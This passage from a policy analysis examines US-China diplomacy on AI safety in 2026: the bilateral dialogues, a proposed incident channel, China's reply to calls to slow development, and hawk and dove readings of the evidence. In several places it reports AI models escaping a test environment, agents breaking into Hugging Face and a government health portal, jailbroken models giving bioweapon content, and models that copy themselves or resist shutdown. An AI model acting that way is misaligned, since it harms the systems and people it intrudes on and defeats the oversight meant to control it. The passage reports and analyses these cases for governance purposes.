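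If "absolute frontier" includes closed models, that aim requires little of a company that trails the American leaders. Removing the data is more informative, because Moonshot did it to a model it was about to release. A model with weaker cyber skills is less useful to the many customers who want to find flaws in their own software, and Moonshot argues that open models help organizations do this. Outsiders can partly check the claim by testing the weights, although someone with suitable data could train some of the missing skills back in.

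Moonshot, too, had another motive. A week before the announcement, China had proposed to ban exports of AI technology that generates malicious software and to restrict tools that find vulnerabilities. Moonshot must have made at least some of its training choices before the draft rules appeared, but it may have known they were coming. In August its K3 model had escaped a British test environment, and an official had since called for vigilance about such models.

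### Moonshot's internal review

Moonshot had been slower to respond to a warning about two of its earlier models. In July 2026, Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, found that it could jailbreak Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, which then discussed how to make biological weapons and commit assassinations. Digi24's *Un model AI chinez a oferit cercetătorilor informații*, which relays a BBC report, reports that Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July, wrote again about a week later, and published a blog post on 12 September. According to Mindgard, Moonshot got in touch only after the BBC asked it for comment, about two months after the first email.

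Moonshot then began an internal review and told the BBC that it welcomed outside contributions to AI safety. It also told Mindgard that its models had generally refused such requests at a high rate in internal evaluations. That may be true, but a jailbreak is designed to bypass those refusals, so a high refusal rate on ordinary requests does not address the finding.

Mindgard did not show that the answers would work, and it sells the kind of testing that the incident suggests is needed. Its founder, Peter Garraghan, defended publishing the finding by saying that he had informed Moonshot and withheld the key details of the method.

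Moonshot's apparent two-month silence on a warning about biological weapons is poor conduct for a company that wants outsiders to trust its internal tests. Press coverage seems to have prompted its reply, which suggests that the company pays some attention to its reputation abroad. In October it also made changes to K3.1 Pro, but these concerned cyber attacks, while Mindgard's most serious finding concerned biology.

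## Talks with Washington and the 2026 call to slow down

Mindgard could only email Moonshot about its jailbroken models and wait, but governments can ask for more. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. That same month, the heads of leading American laboratories called for slower development of the most advanced models, and Chinese state media and diplomats dismissed the idea. Either government can hold talks while giving up very little, whereas slowing down would have required China to sacrifice something. Its response to the call could therefore be better evidence of its priorities than its willingness to talk.

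| Meeting | What the two sides announced on AI | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | No joint result | Whether to meet again |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | How either side could check |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A government dialogue on AI | Subjects, dates and participants |
| Washington, September 2026 | Another round in November and a channel for AI incidents | Staff, triggers and what follows an alert |
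| Shenzhen, November 2026 | China: keep AI under human control. United States: humans involved in major military decisions, and "joint guardrails" | Written terms |

### Geneva and the nuclear statement

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments would talk about AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans wanted to discuss the risks of advanced systems and complained about China's misuse of AI. They had said beforehand that their technology export controls were not up for negotiation. The Chinese delegation, led by a foreign ministry diplomat, objected to those controls and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

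Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. China probably gave up little by agreeing. Neither government had announced any plan to let software launch a nuclear weapon, and the United States, Britain and France had already made the same promise on their own. The commitment is also nearly impossible to verify, because inspectors would need access to both countries' most secret command systems. However, the statement was specific, and both governments included it in their accounts of the meeting. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, an AFP story from May 2026, reported that little further cooperation had followed.

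### The summits in Beijing and Washington

President Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. After the first summit, in Beijing in May, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, SCMP (2026) reported. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the aim was a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. This was an easy subject to agree on, as with the scientists' statement in London.

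The dialogue began in New York on 20 September, a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington. Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the American trade representative, met Vice Premier He Lifeng to discuss trade and economic issues. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua report in China Daily, mentions AI in its headline but in only one sentence of its text. The Chinese commerce ministry nevertheless called the talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

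Bessent had told the American outlet Axios that he expected the talks to cover both open-weight and closed models. Guancha's *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险”* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Axios story, said the two sides planned to spend several hours on AI, trade, rare earths and other economic issues. A limit on open weights would fall mostly on China, which made them an important topic for such a short meeting. Neither side has said what, if anything, they concluded about open weights.

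On the day Xi arrived at the White House, Trump said he expected no new guardrails. In a post quoted by Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), he wrote about AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is," and added that China held the same position. But The Business Times reported in the headline of *‘Under human control’* (2026) that Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs. Both accounts could be accurate if Xi asked for safeguards in general but proposed no specific limits.

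On 26 September, the two governments announced that they would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that they would also speed up work on military crisis communications. They did not settle on a name for the subject. Mint reported that Trump prefers "super intelligence" and said that Xi seemed to like the term, whereas the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording.

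### What Shenzhen added

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters story. Exchanging methods would be useful but would demand little of either side, since Britain's institute already gives its testing software away. Sharing results for named, unreleased models would reveal much more.

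The Chinese account of the meeting was general. Global Times (2026) reported that Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". He had used almost the same words in Shanghai in July.

The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Such an agreement would extend the nuclear statement to a much wider range of military action. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks. China's foreign ministry mentioned no limits on military systems either, according to the Czech outlet Volný's *O životě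 a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

Volný also points out that the Americans have not explained what counts as involving a human. It could mean that a commander must approve every strike, or that a commander can approve an operation once and let software choose the targets. The difference would matter a great deal to an army that hopes to win by deciding faster than its enemy. Without a written text, China could deny having agreed to either version, so the spoken agreement is weaker evidence of Chinese restraint than the nuclear statement.

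Trump then announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, reversing what he had said in September. He gave no details about what the guardrails would contain, when they would be set up or how they would apply to each country, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

### Who would run the incident channel

The channel was still unfinished when the leaders met. In September both governments said they had agreed to establish it. In November, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described an agreement in principle to explore a way for the two governments to notify each other, with its scope and operation unclear. Public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November,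 but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Two economic officials, Bessent and He Lifeng, lead the dialogue. When a reporter asked in October when it would first meet, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman told him to ask the department in charge, Wallstreetcn reported. Bessent and He meet regularly and have their leaders' confidence, which is an advantage, but the AI talks depend on the trade relationship. The two countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and a government angry about tariffs could cancel a meeting on AI along with other talks.

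After the September talks, Bessent said that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months, Phoenix TV reported. Taiwan's United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had confirmed 27 November as the date and were working on the agenda and the list of participants. That report was published before the date, so it does not establish whether the meeting took place. A second round would at least go further than the Geneva talks, which never had one.

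Trump and Xi also agreed in May 2026 to create a Board of Trade, which offers a comparison with the AI dialogue. The board first met by video on 13 November, and its agriculture group met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). The AI dialogue held its session in September, so it has not obviously been slower. But the board had a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of goods, whereas the public agreements on AI contained no number or deadline beyond the date of the next talks.

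### Which incidents would trigger an alert

Experts interviewed by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, had several ideas about which incidents should count. Paul Triolo suggested that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the two sides would concentrate on incidents that injure people or do heavy economic damage, for instance if an AI system knocked a hospital offline in a cyberattack that nobody intended. His Brookings colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished research accidents from deliberate attacks and said both leaders should be told quickly of any incident affecting nuclear command systems.

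Three incidents from 2026 show how much the choice matters. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which would qualify under Triolo's test because it involved unauthorized access to an American company's systems. It probably would not qualify under Chan's, because nobody reported physical harm or a large economic loss. An OpenAI agent also breached an Australian government health portal, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped a British test environment. A strict reading of Triolo's test would exclude both because they happened outside the United States and China, even though American officials would want to know about a Chinese model escaping its controls. A rule based on the developer's nationality would cover all three incidents.

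A lower threshold would produce more alerts, and each one would reveal something to a rival, so a government might prefer a threshold so high that it would rarely have to report anything. China would give up almost nothing by agreeing to a channel with such a threshold.

### What would make the channel costly

Triolo told VOA that for the channel to work, both countries would first have to require their major AI companies to report incidents to their own governments, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. China already has binding rules on reporting some incidents, so it may need less new legislation than the United States. But officials would still have to specify that a model evading its controls during internal testing counts as a reportable incident, and punish companies that don't report. Few companies would welcome such a rule, because they would have to disclose failures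 that never reach the public.

Even a strict rule cannot make a company report an incident it does not know it caused. Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in on the 16th, but OpenAI did not conclude until the 20th that its agents had probably been responsible, according to its August technical report. Until then, the American government could not have named the source with any confidence. A useful rule would therefore have to cover suspected incidents, and governments would have to accept some false alarms.

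Staff are a smaller expense. Triolo expects the channel to need some dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutions or at new regulatory bodies. The China AI Safety and Development Association had no staff of its own as of October 2025, so the job would more naturally fall to one of its members or to a ministry. A team of twenty would be a trivial expense for either government. In Quek's terms it would be an installment cost, but one so small that a government without real concern could easily keep paying it.

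The biggest drawback of reporting an AI incident would be embarrassment. Suppose a Chinese laboratory finds that an unreleased model has copied itself to a server outside the company. Reporting this would reveal to Washington that the laboratory has such a model, that its security failed, and perhaps which methods it uses. American officials could cite the report to argue for tighter chip controls. A government that expects to be punished for reporting an incident has a strong reason to stay silent, even if it fears losing control of AI. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

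The United States would face the same problem, and most publicly known incidents so far have involved American models. If the channel had existed in July, Washington might have had to send the first embarrassing message. That makes the channel attractive to Beijing at first, but comparable incidents caused by Chinese models would be a harder test of China's concern.

Both governments could also stop using the channel when relations are bad. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The channel would be a stronger signal if China kept answering during such a dispute. A small test came on 16 November, just before the Shenzhen summit, when the United States restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. China opposed the curbs and threatened countermeasures, but the summit went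 ahead. Xi had other reasons to hold it, such as trade and Taiwan, so it is weak evidence of how much he values the AI talks.

### The September call and China's response

The call to slow down came from companies rather than the American government. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the idea of slowing frontier AI development.

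Chinese newspapers responded within two days. CNA reports that Global Times, which belongs to the party's main newspaper group, called Anthropic's proposal a "Cold War playbook" meant to hold back Chinese AI through technological barriers and a regulatory monopoly. China Daily, another state newspaper, called the three men's appeal a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. It compared the arrangement to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced".

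The foreign ministry was less specific. Its spokesman Guo Jiakun said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance and serve nobody. He called for open and inclusive AI development that benefits everyone. Two weeks later he said China was willing to keep talking with the United States through the government dialogue, and that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI, Xinhua reported.

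None of these responses denied outright that AI could escape control. Global Times warned that excluding China from global innovation would raise the risk of losing control. That same month, TC260's new governance framework included examples of models evading control. If such warnings are fearmongering, Chinese officials are guilty of it too. The ministry may have objected less to the claim that AI is dangerous than to how the Americans used that claim.

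### What slowing down would have cost China

A joint slowdown would affect the follower differently from the leader. Suppose that Chinese laboratories are six months behind American ones, close to ChinaTalk's estimate, and that both advance at the same speed. If both halved their speed, the gap in capability would stay the same, but Chinese laboratories would take twelve months instead of six to match each new American capability.

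If only the Americans slowed to half speed, Chinese laboratories would gain half a month on them every month and catch up after twelve months. In practice it would probably take longer, because the Chinese laboratories would have less and less to learn from the Americans.

The length of the delay matters for national security. On 13 September China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure, according to CNA. If China could not build an equivalent model, a joint slowdown would leave it exposed to each new American model for longer. But a slowdown would also give defenders more time to repair their systems before the next model arrived.

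### Two readings of the refusal

The first reading is that China's refusal shows weak concern about catastrophe. A government that took the danger seriously could have said it shared the fear while rejecting the Americans' terms and proposing its own. China has proposed neither a limit on the pace of development nor independent monitors inside AI companies. CNA notes that since early 2026 China has instead been pushing to bring AI into every industry. Its leaders' public response favored growth over lower risk.

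Beijing could also have welcomed the call while giving up almost nothing. It could have praised the Americans for their caution, urged them to start immediately and promised nothing about its own laboratories. Even an insincere government that wanted only to catch up would have had reason to do this. China did not, which suggests that it did not want to strengthen the case for slowing down at all, perhaps because others would then have asked what Chinese companies would do.

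But China could sincerely fear catastrophe and still refuse. Such a state would be reluctant to accept terms that its rivals had drafted without it, especially when those rivals benefit from the existing order. Amodei had argued in a January 2025 essay that strict controls on chip exports could give the United States and its allies a lasting lead over China. A Chinese official who remembered that essay could reasonably suspect that a slowdown was meant to make the lead permanent. Yoder's work on reassurance suggests that even a sincere state would have much to lose from such a concession.

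Later events gave Chinese officials more reason for suspicion. Within a few days in November, the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries and tightened access to chips. Asked about the agreement, a foreign ministry spokeswoman said that countries should not draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles in AI, China News Service reported. China Daily had made much the same complaint about the laboratories in September.

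The second reading better explains why China rejected the American terms than why it offered none of its own. Chinese officials had access to scientists who had already helped write proposals in the International Dialogues. Beijing could have put forward any of these without accepting Amodei's leadership or a chip embargo. Its silence on them is stronger evidence of limited concern than its editorials against Anthropic.

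Even so, the refusal should only modestly change an observer's estimate of how credible China's commitments are. Someone who thinks nearly any government six months behind in AI would have refused learns almost nothing from it. China's response to a proposal that it had helped write and that offered some relief from chip restrictions in return would be much more informative. The "joint guardrails" that Trump announced could provide that kind of evidence if the two sides ever write them down.

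### Washington also declined

The American government did not accept the laboratories' call to slow research either. According to Guancha's summary of the Axios story, the administration explicitly rejected it days before Bessent met He Lifeng. In Shenzhen, Trump warned against rules that would "control or stifle" the technology, but also said people had to be careful with it. After the summit, Bessent argued that keeping American laboratories in the lead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyber attacks, according to the Reuters story in the Straits Times.

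Each government therefore cited the other as a reason not to slow down. Asia Times (2026) reported that some Chinese commentators had claimed in July that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared losing its lead. American officials feared that restraint would hand that lead to China. Anyone who takes China's refusal as proof that it does not fear catastrophe would have to conclude the same about the United States.

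The companies could not have slowed American AI development by themselves. They could promise to restrain their own laboratories, but not Google, Meta or any company that joined the race later, and they had no power over chip exports. If Xi had accepted the call in September, he would have agreed to a bargain that the American president had refused to make.

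## How American hawks and doves read the same evidence

Americans can draw opposite conclusions from many of the same facts, including China's refusal to slow down in September 2026. In this debate, hawks think Washington should discount Chinese talk about AI safety, and doves think the talk offers something to build on. The labels cover only that question. Someone can be a hawk about Taiwan and a dove about AI, and some people who distrust Beijing do not find AI especially dangerous.

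### The hawks' case

Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, make a hawkish argument that does not depend on Chinese leaders lying. In *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, 2023), they recall that the worst nuclear disaster of the Cold War happened in 1986 at Chernobyl, an obscure power station in Ukraine, while most of the world was focused on the arms race. A flawed reactor design and a series of operators' mistakes caused the accident, and "authoritarian crisis bungling" made it worse. They see a similar danger in the AI competition, and warn that Beijing's rush to progress has invited disaster before.

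Soviet leaders did not want a reactor to explode, and a Chinese leader can likewise sincerely fear a catastrophe and still run a system that produces one, if people rush the work and hide bad news from their superiors. In January 2020, for example, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about the illness that became known as Covid-19. Costly signals do not resolve this worry, because they are evidence of what the sender wants, not of its competence. How Chinese companies and officials act after something goes wrong is better evidence, and Moonshot's apparent two-month silence after Mindgard's warning supports the hawks' view.

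Someone with this worry would naturally favor limiting what China can build. The subtitle of a newsletter interview with the two researchers, *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, suggests that restrictions on China's chips may reduce the probability of an AI disaster.

The comparison with Chernobyl has limits. Several of the most serious AI accidents of 2026 happened to American companies. Ding and Anderson note in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Anthropic and OpenAI both reported models that evaded security controls over the summer and attacked outside websites. The Soviet Union also changed its conduct five months after Chernobyl, when it signed a convention that obliges states to warn others of nuclear accidents whose effects may cross borders. An authoritarian government with a bad record can accept such a duty, although the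 Soviet Union did so only after a disaster.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, bases his doubts on the rivalry between the two countries. According to VOA, he told a panel that the limited results of the September summit may be near the most the relationship allows. The United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates talks on cooperation. McGuire still sees some use in dialogue because it could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. Someone who shares his view can accept that many Chinese officials are frightened and still expect little from their promises.

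In November 2026, hawks in Congress renewed their push for stricter controls on chip exports. According to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, an alleged espionage scandal at the chip designer Nvidia had emboldened them. The scandal had nothing to do with Chinese safety promises. If American policy changes for reasons like this, a Chinese company can expect little reward in Washington for good conduct, so it has less reason to either send a costly signal or fake one.

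President Trump told CBS's *60 Minutes* that month that the risks of AI were manageable and that he didn't "mind guardrails", but that he opposed rules that would leave the United States far behind China. "We're leading number one. And China has no guardrails, by the way," he added, according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. In September he had called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax and suggested that people who attacked AI might be helping China. Anyone who shares his view that AI takeover is a hoax has little reason to care whether China sincerely fears losing control of AI.

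### The doves' case

The most careful dovish argument is Sheehan's *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), published a few weeks after the party's Third Plenum called for AI safety oversight. As evidence, he traces how concern about catastrophe moved from scientists to the party's leaders.

In 2021 Wen Gao, the director of a major Chinese AI laboratory, co-wrote a paper on the risks of AI as capable as humans. He and his co-authors argued that if such a system kept improving itself until it far surpassed people, the result would "inevitably be catastrophic" without sufficient countermeasures. Gao had political as well as scientific influence, having led a Politburo study session on AI. Sheehan notes that senior Chinese academics tend to have more say in policy than their American peers, while Chinese business leaders have less. Also in 2021, the science ministry's expert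 committee wrote that AI should always remain under human control, a principle Xi included in the global governance initiative he introduced in October 2023.

Sheehan also examines where the plenum's sentence on AI appears. The Central Committee listed AI with other threats to public safety and dealt with AI-generated content in a separate section, so he is confident that the sentence is not about censorship. This is evidence against assuming that *anquan* in a party document must mean political control.

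Sheehan acknowledges the weak points. China had reason to sign the Bletchley Declaration regardless of any fears about AI, because its officials worried about being excluded from international rules, and he left open whether the signature reflected concern or maneuvering. In its official explanation of the plenum's text, the party mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, but not the dangers that worry Western safety researchers. A few weeks later, an opinion article in the party's main newspaper came closer by calling for research into "frontier safety technology" for large models. Sheehan also quotes a long-standing party phrase that describes failure to develop as the greatest threat to security. He thought binding agreements on frontier AI were very unlikely.

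Sheehan instead recommends narrow technical cooperation that requires little trust. During the Cold War, the United States shared technology with the Soviet Union to prevent accidental nuclear detonations, because this made Americans safer too. Sheehan concedes that nobody has invented an equivalent for AI. If someone did, the United States would have a reason to share it even if China had broken all its promises.

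MIRI reads the Chinese statements more expansively, as evidence that China wants to coordinate on AI. Its collection includes Xi's July 2026 call to "forestall loss of control" through laws, monitoring and emergency response, as well as remarks by scientists. On a panel with Senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, Zeng Yi said there was no scientific evidence that superintelligence could be kept safe enough to rule out catastrophe, and no practical way to do it. A hawk could accept every quotation as accurate and remain unconvinced, because the list contains only statements, and later ones often repeat earlier ones. Warnings from Zeng and Yao are also better evidence of their own views than of the views of the ministries that would have to act.

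American doves can use evidence from Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, though he is not one of them. In a CNA story, he said that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks and differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised". Tse has Chinese developers as clients and an interest in good relations between the two sides. Even if he is right, the difference in priorities matters, because a government can agree that AI might escape control and still rank that danger below growth, which is what hawks expect Beijing to do.

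Thorbecke argues that the party is obsessed with control, so it has little incentive to let autonomous machines operate unchecked if they could threaten its hold on power. This is persuasive about what Beijing would like to avoid, but it doesn't establish that Chinese officials can recognize the danger in time, or that they would accept a delay while an American rival moved ahead. Thorbecke also mentions a Shanghai safety laboratory with ties to Fudan University that tested five leading open-weight models and found the building blocks of a loss of control already present. She thinks such work weakens the American argument that China makes it impossible for anyone to slow down.

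Paul Triolo and Kyle Chan, who discussed the incident channel with VOA, avoid most of this dispute by focusing on which accidents the two governments should report to each other. Such a channel can be useful even if the governments doubt each other's motives. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology was even less ambitious, telling VOA that the most realistic goal was for the two countries to discuss how each sees the risks and what each can do within its own system.

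### People who fit neither camp

Some people think the danger is real and want both agreements with China and limits on its access to advanced chips. Shakeel Hashim took this position in Transformer in December 2025, after DeepSeek released V3.2 with a system card that didn't mention safety tests. He thought the omission raised doubts about whether China takes AI safety seriously. In his view, it strengthened the case for chip controls and, unfortunately, the argument for American companies to race and cut corners, but it also made international agreements more urgent.

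Hashim's conclusions are compatible if chip controls allow time to reach an agreement, but they conflict if Beijing demands relief from the controls in return for one, as Chinese diplomats began to do in Geneva in 2024. Washington would then have to decide whether to give up some of its controls for a promise it could not fully check.

Dario Amodei holds a similar combination of views and has a commercial interest in both. He argued for strict chip controls in 2025 and for pacing frontier AI development, with global cooperation, in September 2026. In a second essay that November, he proposed compulsory risk assessments, independent audits, and restrictions on models that fail safety requirements, according to IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026). Chip controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, but his proposed rules would also apply to Anthropic, so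 they are better evidence of concern.

The AI safety researchers who studied the China AI Safety and Development Association also fall between the hawks and the doves. They cautioned in AI Frontiers that relative progress, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests, was not evidence that concern was high in absolute terms.

### The same facts, read two ways

Hawks can cite the unpublished frameworks as evidence of cheap talk, since Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI promised to publish them by a deadline, missed it, and faced no consequences. Doves can answer that eight of the twenty signers failed to publish, that Zhipu says it runs private tests, and that a Chinese company may think the state should set red lines. AI Frontiers reported that global compliance was patchy, which supports the doves, and that no Chinese signer had complied, which supports the hawks.

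The hawk's reading is more convincing here. Even if the state should draw the red lines, the companies could have described their own tests and explained whom they would notify. But the evidence concerns three companies, two of which are not among China's best-known developers. We can infer less from it about DeepSeek or Alibaba, which never signed, and almost nothing about China's leadership.

Hawks and doves are both right about China's AI registration system, but they are mostly describing different features of it. Hawks point out that officials test mainly for political and other illegal content. Doves focus on the power officials have, and recall that Chinese companies held back chatbots for months in 2023 while the regulator finished its rules. Sheehan made a related point about China's earlier rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, which required safety evaluations aimed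 at harmful content but also gave regulators tools for governing AI.

Hawks and doves mainly disagree about whether those tools will ever serve a purpose other than censorship. The mandatory standard for AI agents that China is drafting may help settle this, because a government interested only in censorship would have little reason to make developers prove that an agent cannot break out of a test environment.

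A hawk will notice that DeepSeek's policy lets the company judge itself and loosens its rule each time a rival releases a stronger open model. A dove will notice that nobody forced DeepSeek to publish any conditions, and that it paid for an outside assessment it could not veto. Neither can be sure yet, because no DeepSeek model is known to have reached the level at which the policy would seriously burden the company.

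Other Chinese companies' cuts to their models' hacking abilities are even harder to interpret. Ding and Anderson report that the latest models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have weaker offensive skills and better defensive ones. The change followed the export ban the commerce ministry proposed in October. Charles Li of TeamT5, which tracks cyber activity in Asia, told them that Beijing increasingly sees such abilities as strategic assets it should control.

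According to Li, China might be keeping the best hacking tools for itself. That would make the cuts poor evidence of concern about catastrophe, but foreigners would still be safer because the weakened models would give hackers less to work with. The month before, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike had said that hackers used a DeepSeek model against organizations in 14 countries. Outsiders could learn more about the ministry's motives by comparing the downloadable models with those that the same companies supply to customers inside China, if they could get access to both.

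### Claims that the evidence contradicts

Trump's statement that China has no guardrails is false. Chinese companies need approval before offering a chatbot to the public, and regulators test the models themselves. American federal law has no equivalent. Trump may have meant something narrower, since *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) paraphrases him as saying that China had no restrictions of the kind that would put the United States in second place. That claim is also hard to defend, given the delays of 2023 and the October 2026 proposal, which could limit the overseas deployment of Chinese models that officials judge "world-leading". However, no Chinese rule in force specifically requires companies to guard against catastrophe.

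Chinese officials mean more than censorship when they talk about AI safety. The binding rules mostly concern political content, but officials have warned in three successive versions of the governance framework about models that copy themselves or resist shutdown.

Doves overstate their case too. The researchers say in AI Frontiers that the December 2024 industry pledge closely mirrors the Seoul commitments. The wording is often close, but the pledge lacks the thresholds, the deadline and the promise to stop, the parts an outsider could have used to catch a signer breaking its word.

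Thorbecke makes two smaller mistakes. She writes that 3.6% of 857 Chinese releases came with a published safety report, but SemiAnalysis found that only 1.1% had safety results at or before launch. She also presents loss of control as new in the 2026 governance framework, but the first version raised it in 2024. Correcting the second mistake would strengthen her argument, because Chinese officials had been writing about the danger for longer than she suggests.

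MIRI's account is selective, though not false. MIRI updated its collection on 13 October 2026, a month after China's foreign ministry dismissed the American laboratories' warnings as fearmongering, but did not mention the ministry's response.

### Why a costly signal can divide its audience

Correcting these errors would not bring the two sides together, because people also differ in how they judge a signal whose cost nobody disputes. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) studied this in *The Price of Peace*, using survey experiments about the Iran nuclear deal. Standard theories treat a signal's cost as a property of the signal itself. The experiments tested whether it also depends on who receives it. It might, because people tend to accept information that fits their wider beliefs and look for faults in information that does not, which psychologists call motivated reasoning.

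People who were already fairly trusting became more trusting after the reassuring act, while suspicious people, who most needed reassurance, changed their views less. The act therefore widened the gap between the two groups.

The 2015 Iran deal is a discouraging precedent. Iran removed most of its enriched uranium, took many of its centrifuges out of use and let in international inspectors. It gave up more than any Chinese AI company has, and its steps were far easier to check. The United States still left the agreement in May 2018, partly over matters outside it, such as Iran's missiles.

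Under Bayes's rule, two people can see the same signal and end up disagreeing more than before. The table uses invented numbers and the costly pledge from the worked example, which 90% of serious laboratories and 15% of unserious ones would make. The dove starts with a 50% estimate that a laboratory is serious, and the first hawk starts with 10%. The second hawk also starts with 10% but suspects that 60% of unserious laboratories would make the same pledge to impress Washington.

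| Observer | Before | After one costly signal | After a second, independent one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove | 50% | 86% | 97% |
| Hawk who accepts the 15% figure | 10% | 40% | 80% |
| Hawk who puts it at 60% | 10% | 14% | 20% |

The first hawk starts far from the dove, but two signals bring him most of the way to the dove's view. The second hawk barely moves, and the gap between him and the dove grows from 40 points to 77. He may have good reasons for his high figure, such as the rewards that Beijing or European regulators might offer. He may also be engaging in motivated reasoning, raising the figure because he dislikes the conclusion that a lower one would support.

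Later experiments suggest that reassurance is harder to signal than aggression. In *Quick on the Draw*, Kim (2022) found that Americans saw another country mobilizing even a small part of its army as a credible sign of aggression, but did not see it removing a large part as conciliatory. If the same holds for AI, one untested release could undo the effect of several careful ones.

Officials usually judge a rival in groups, which may not judge better than individuals. In a large experiment by Kertzer and his colleagues, groups started with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did and revised them less when new information arrived. The study was about resolve, so the result may not apply to reassurance. But it suggests that an American committee that formed its opinion of Chinese AI companies in 2023 could be slow to notice if those companies changed.

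One reply to this research is that intelligence analysts have more information than survey participants and stronger professional reasons to be accurate, though the experiment on groups gives some reason for doubt. Another is that a Chinese signal does not have to persuade every hawk. In the worked example, restraint became worthwhile at a two-in-three chance that China was sincere, so a signal only has to move officials whose estimates are just below that. The two sides can also choose arrangements whose value does not depend on trust, such as the shared nuclear safety technology in Sheehan's example or inspections that would catch cheating.

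The most practical response is to decide what would count as evidence of credibility before seeing any. A hawk who has already estimated that only 15% of companies that aren't serious about safety would publish damaging test results cannot easily raise that estimate to 60% after a company publishes some.

### What each side says would change its mind

The doves have been more willing to name developments that would clarify Beijing's intentions. Sheehan named two in 2024, and the researchers in AI Frontiers named another a year later. Hashim's complaint about DeepSeek implies a fourth, and Drexel and Kelley's essay implies a fifth.

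| Test | China by December 2026 | American laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rules make developers test for frontier risks (Sheehan) | No such rule in force | No federal rule; California requires a framework that the company must follow |
| A national institute that tests frontier models (Sheehan) | An association without its own staff or budget, as last reported | A federal unit tests models, but cooperation is voluntary |
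| Companies keep the commitments they sign (AI Frontiers) | No Chinese signer at Seoul has published its framework | Nine of eleven published one; several later weakened promises to pause |
| Safety tests accompany a release (Transformer, implied) | Tencent did this for Hy4; most releases have had none | Common for flagship models, less clear for smaller ones |
| Candor after an accident (Foreign Affairs, implied) | Moonshot replied to Mindgard only after the BBC called | OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their models' break-ins |

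By Sheehan's own tests, the two years after his article were disappointing. The first development he set as a test has not happened, and the second has happened mostly in name. A dove who took those tests seriously in 2024 should be less confident now, although the outside testing that Tencent and DeepSeek arranged in late 2026 would restore some confidence.

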